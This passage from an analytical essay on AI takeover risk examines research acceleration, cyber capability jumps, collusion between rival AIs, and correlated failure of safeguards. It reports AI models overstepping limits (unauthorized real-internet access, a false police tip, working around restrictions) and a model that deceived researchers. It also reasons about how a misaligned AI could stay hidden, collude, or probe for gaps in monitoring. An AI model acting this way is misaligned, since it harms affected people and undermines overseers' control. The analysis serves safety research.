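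2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power too. In a simple model where the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making it three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as fast.

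Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Either AI's help has grown greatly since then or some of these figures are wrong. Measures of output can mislead. Anthropic's engineers write eight times as much code as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

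Cotra and Mowshowitz both point out that simply extrapolating the trend leads to superintelligence, or to AI that fully automates its own improvement, within about a year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. But Cotra's model suggests that chips for experiments could be one. Without more chips, the speed of software progress would grow with the square root of labour, so a hundred times as much labour would make progress only ten times as fast.

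By the same formula, an escaped AI would be at a serious disadvantage. If it had as much research labour as its former developer but only a hundredth of the computing power for experiments, its software would improve at a tenth of the developer's speed. It would do better to stay inside the company and quietly steer the research. People's chances of stopping it would then depend on whether they noticed.

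METR's findings and Epoch AI's are compatible, because AI can help researchers a great deal without being able to replace them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

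A company can speed up its research without pulling ahead if its rivals are speeding up as well. OpenAI reports that AI is accelerating its research too. If all the leading developers accelerate together, the first superintelligent system may have competitors only weeks or months behind. However, the table above shows that even a lead of weeks could matter by then.

### A sudden jump in one skill

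Hacking is the best-documented case of a sudden jump in a skill that could give an AI a major strategic advantage. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability and restricted access so that selected organizations could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June.

A hacker has to find a weakness and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was therefore probably closer to four months than seven, and the two intervals overlap.

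The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret. Across the 21 organizations that Epoch AI examined, recorded serious weaknesses in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free model use to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with as much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked code library on which the maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools.

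An attack requires both finding weaknesses and exploiting them, so a big improvement in one skill matters less than the benchmark suggests if the other has hardly changed. But if earlier models were already good at finding weaknesses, they may have lacked only the ability to write good exploits.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and that no other model completed it. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

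The lead may not last. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model's general jump in ability may have come from an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case later models would fall back toward the trend. That would make a lasting lead less likely, but an AI would need its advantage only for as long as an attack took.

Defenders got Mythos Preview first because Anthropic controlled it and gave them access. A misaligned system with the same ability would not give its targets a few months' warning. The review also covers only one skill in one family of models, so it does not show how suddenly an unreleased model might improve at persuasion or biology, where people may not be able to patch weaknesses as quickly.

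### Whether rivals would stop it or join it

If no AI system gets far ahead, several capable ones will exist when one turns against people. Kraus hopes that some of the others would oppose it, while Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate with each other at humanity's expense. Which outcome is more likely depends first on whether the other systems are aligned.

An aligned rival has no reason to join a misaligned system's attempt to take control. If three rivals are capable enough to affect the outcome and each has an independent 0.5 chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 0.875. The chance is lower if their developers make the same mistakes. For an aligned system to help, people must also give it enough access without giving the same access to a misaligned system that only seems helpful.

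A misaligned rival might help people too, if it expected to gain more from that than from a conspiracy. Suppose the two systems would have a 60% chance of winning together and would then split the world equally. Joining is then worth 0.3 of the world to the rival, so if people credibly promise it 0.05 for reporting the plot, it will still join. But if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that its partner would share after winning, joining is worth 0.03, and it gains more by reporting.

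Much therefore depends on whether AIs can trust each other more than they trust people. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligences could make reliable agreements by reasoning about each other's code, and that humans couldn't take part in these agreements. This is plausible for minds far more capable than ours but much less so for the first systems that could do serious damage, since nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its parameters. Those early systems could also suspect that their developers had invented the other conspirator as a test. On the other hand, people would have to convince an AI that they would keep their promises to it, and they have no practice at this.

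AI systems that refuse to cooperate with each other can also endanger people. In Sotala's scenario, competition leads an AI to attack people to protect itself from a stronger AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats such interactions as a separate kind of risk, in which nobody can trace the harm to a single agent.

Even a loyal rival AI system of equal ability can't prevent every attack. It could look for software weaknesses and patch them before an attacker found them. But to stop an engineered plague, it would have to detect the outbreak, design a vaccine and rely on people to make and distribute it, while the attacker would only have to release the pathogen. Rivals are therefore a much better safeguard against one system dominating the world than against a system with only a major strategic advantage.

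### What would change the picture

Some observations would make a decisive advantage for one system more plausible, and others would support the view that rivals could contain it.

| Subject | Would support a decisive advantage | Would support a check by rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Leads, including unreleased models | The gap widens with each generation | Rivals catch up within months of each jump |
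| Automated research | An AI invents training methods as good as the best human ones and uses them to improve its successor | Agents still need people to choose and check the work |
| Pace of progress | One company keeps accelerating without many more chips | Progress slows for lack of chips, or speeds up equally everywhere |
| Dangerous skills | A model defeats well-defended systems before anyone can prepare | Defenders with slightly weaker models stop most attacks |
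| Behavior of rival systems | Models from different developers hide each other's misconduct | They report it even when they could gain by hiding it |

Evidence from public models seems to favor the right-hand column on both leads and automated research. The findings on pace at Anthropic point the other way, but they come from one company and include no comparable measurement of its rivals. The behavior of rival systems will be the hardest to judge. A model that reports another's misconduct in a test may do so because it recognizes the test, which would be a treacherous turn involving two systems instead of one.

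## Whether safeguards fail together

Rival AIs, monitoring and the law would give people three chances to stop a misaligned system, but only if the same thing can't defeat all three. Take again three safeguards that all have to fail, each with an independent 0.1 chance of failing, so that the risk is 0.001. Now add a 0.05 chance of some event, Z, that defeats all three at once. Writing A, B and C for the separate failures, the top event is

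T = Z + A · B · C

and its probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. Z is a first-order cut set and accounts for about 98% of the risk, much as the relay did in the pressure tank. The table shows how little some obvious improvements would help. Any added safeguard also has a 0.1 chance of failing on its own.

| Change | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.051 |
| Halve each safeguard's own chance of failing | 0.050 |
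| Add a fourth safeguard that Z also defeats | 0.050 |
| Halve the chance of Z | 0.026 |
| Add a fourth safeguard that Z does not affect | 0.005 |

Testing the safeguards one at a time wouldn't reveal that they tend to fail together. Each would fail about 14.5% of the time, and someone who assumed the failures were independent would cube that and put the chance of all three failing at 0.3%, a seventeenth of the true figure.

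A cause that defeats only two of the three safeguards is less serious, because the third still has to fail. If such a cause had the same 0.05 chance of occurring, the total chance of all three failing would be about 0.006.

### What could defeat several safeguards at once

Pessimists argue that the misaligned system itself could cause several safeguards to fail together. Safety tests, human reviewers and monitoring software all rely on what a system does or reveals while it is being checked, so a system capable enough to deceive one of them may well deceive the others. How many it can deceive depends on how capable it is. For example, a system could fool a hurried reviewer but not a tool that examines its internal workings.

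Wide use of a single model could also make safeguards fail together. If banks, hospitals and power companies all run the same model, a flaw in it appears in all of them at once. Copies that check other copies would have the flaw too, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki want reviewers that don't all rely on one model. Different models can also share weaknesses if their developers train them the same way.

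Commercial pressure can weaken several safeguards at once. A company in a hurry may shorten its tests, give a model more access than it needs and lobby against regulation. On a diagram, these would look like separate failures by separate departments. The same pressure affects three of the four layers in Cappelen and colleagues' model, because it makes a ban, careful alignment and thorough oversight harder to accept. A general lack of competence, which Soares thinks links his requirements, could weaken the same three layers even without commercial pressure.

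### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far alignment techniques share the conditions in which they fail. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions:

- Cost: developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax", meaning whatever they give up to make a system safe.
- Leap: AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
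- Deception: systems start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to undermine the safeguards.
- Spillover: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Carry-over: good behavior in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

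In the table, "perhaps" marks points that Dung and Mai leave open or on which their own table and discussion differ.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's ratings steer the model | Leap, deception, spillover, judging, carry-over |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | Leap, deception, collusion, spillover, judging, carry-over |
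| Weak-to-strong | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Leap, deception, collusion, spillover, judging, carry-over |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a human judge picks the winner | Leap, collusion, spillover, judging, carry-over; perhaps cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Deception, carry-over |
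| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | Cost, carry-over; perhaps deception, collusion |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals | Cost; perhaps leap, collusion |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure conditions, so a developer who uses all three has much less protection than three independent safeguards would provide. Dung and Mai attribute most of this overlap to a common procedure. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and then adjust its behavior. All three techniques belong to that later stage and depend on evaluations of the model's work.

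These safeguards are also the cheap ones, which gives companies a reason to use them and leave out Scientist AI and iterated amplification, whose weaknesses are different. Commercial pressure can therefore make safeguards fail together by influencing which ones a company adopts, even if it doesn't weaken any one of them.

Dung and Mai's analysis is exploratory and based on reasoning about the techniques rather than experiments. They counted a condition if it gave a technique a "non-negligible" chance of failing, which is much weaker than certain failure. The five shared conditions are therefore only possible single points of failure. But there is some experimental evidence of joint failure. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of a model with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. Three standard kinds of safety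 training together did not remove the backdoor.

The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and regulation. It covers only alignment, one of the six barriers in Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence. It gives a good reason not to count seven alignment techniques as seven barriers, but the other five barriers might still hold if all seven techniques failed.

### Claude on the real internet

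Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a small-scale example of failures with a common cause. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

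That mistake undermined more than one safeguard. Containment failed outright, and the filters that normally limit Claude's hacking were already off. Turning them off is standard in these tests, but it is reasonable only while containment holds. Claude's restraint was probably weaker too, because it had been told to treat everything around it as a simulation. This doesn't fully excuse Claude, since Anthropic also found that it tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real and was willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

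Detection was only partly successful. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude could create a shared blind spot. However, the scan did not depend on Claude's judgment, and METR is now conducting its own investigation.

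A test by the UK's AI Security Institute started with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model's safeguards against hacking were again off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. With no barrier to the internet, much depended on whether the model stayed within its task. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard.

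Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers milder cases. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an incident involving Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and perform tasks on random web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder and, on July 18, used a police form to submit a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting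 forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The model's judgment failed, the instructions had a gap, and monitoring missed both problems for ten weeks. Spam screening outside Anthropic stopped the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to them. This supports the optimists' view that ordinary defences can stop harm from AI as well as from people. But nobody had planned for spam screening to make up for a failure at an AI company, and a more convincing tip might have reached a detective.

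A failure that nobody notices has more time to coincide with another. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tire, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. If a monitor breaks once a year and stays broken for ten weeks because nobody notices, it is down for about a fifth of the year. If somebody notices and fixes it within a day, it is down for about 0.3% of the year.

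The engineer fears that AI developers will train models to pass tests for deception, which would hide failures that had been visible. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about training against detectors of bad thoughts. If a model learns only to deceive the test, the training has damaged both the model and the test, which was the safeguard meant to reveal that damage.

After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also built tools that, when tested, blocked every case in its report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the next one may be different. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not give the number of incidents, how many transcripts it had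 reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how often any of these safeguards fail, or how often they fail together.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Later safeguards worked in the case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

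Alignment had failed, but the model's attempts at deception did not defeat every check. Evaluation caught the failure, and OpenAI acted on the result despite commercial pressure and its plan to launch the model in October.

However, this was a fairly easy test of whether a company can resist that pressure. As Gangwar notes, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models a week before the news, so it still had new products to sell. A company with nothing else to offer and a rival about to overtake it would have a harder choice. People also hear only about cases in which testing worked, because nobody would know about a deception that succeeded.

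### Accidents and adversaries

These cases don't show how safeguards would perform against a capable system trying to defeat them. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It thinks Claude wrote the police tip only as example content and was not trying to mislead anyone for a purpose. A persistent model gets through a gap in the safeguards when its task happens to lead there, while an adversary would search for gaps.

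Safeguards with independent gaps protect people well against accidents but much less well against an opponent that can keep trying. Suppose three such safeguards each have a gap in a tenth of all situations. A system that misbehaves at random gets past all three one time in a thousand. A system that can try a thousand different situations has a 63% chance of finding at least one where all three safeguards have a gap, and a system that already knows of such a situation needs only one attempt.

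Early detection restores some of that protection. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading somebody to notice and shut the system down, the system's chance of eventually getting through falls from 63% to about 9%. A ten-week delay like the one in Philadelphia would give the system time for many more attempts.

The small incidents are better evidence about developers than about future AI. They show that a skilled company can connect a test to the internet by mistake, miss some of the relevant records and leave a gap in its instructions. A more capable model would not prevent these mistakes and could take more advantage of them. The incidents don't show that such a model would get past governments, rival systems and everyone else who might stop it.

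### Safeguards that fail differently

Optimists can reply that engineers know how to deal with common causes by choosing safeguards that work in different ways, so that whatever defeats one is unlikely to defeat the rest. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over more reliable ones. In the example with a 0.05 common cause, adding a safeguard that fails 1% of the time but shares that cause leaves the risk at about 0.05, while adding one that fails half the time, but independently, cuts it to about 0.025.

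The combination they find most promising is debate with representation engineering. Their analysis considers one condition at a time and finds that only carry-over could defeat both. But two conditions together could also be enough. Early deception could defeat representation engineering while collusion defeats debate, and systems inclined to deceive people are presumably more inclined to collude. If each condition has a 0.1 chance and they are independent, the probability of both is 0.01. If collusion instead has a 0.6 chance once systems are deceptive, the probability of both is 0.06.

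If Scientist AI were added, no single condition on the list could defeat all three techniques. In practice, though, it is difficult to get anyone to use the techniques. As of 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained with debate, and they expected Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future. They suggest that governments fund Scientist AI, since private companies fear falling behind. They also recommend keeping alternative methods in reserve. For example, if systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a way of training that made this less likely.

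Developers can add some diversity to their safeguards without a new kind of AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This could work even if the model's alignment has failed and somebody has misconfigured the test environment, which was the combination behind the four hacking incidents. The classifier might still fail against a system that had learned what it looks for, and it depends on the same company for maintenance, unlike an outside investigator such as METR.

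It is hard to establish that safeguards are different enough to fail independently. No AI developer could yet show this, as the FAA's proposed definition requires, for a system more capable than any it has tested. Yudkowsky would add that a superintelligence could defeat very different safeguards by different means, so variety would not help. This is plausible for safeguards that have to withstand a superintelligence, but less so for those that act before one exists, such as a treaty that stops anyone from building it.

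Even those earlier safeguards can fail from a shared cause. MIRI's reliability engineer starts from the 5% to 10% risk of extinction given in a survey of AI experts, though the engineer thinks the true risk is much higher. The engineer very roughly expects an international ban on superintelligence to cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and a massive investment in alignment research to cut it by another factor of ten. Starting from 5%, the two together would reduce it to between 0.05% and 0.005%. But both need governments to act. If there is a 20% chance that governments do neither, the risk is still about 1%, however well the two measures would have worked.
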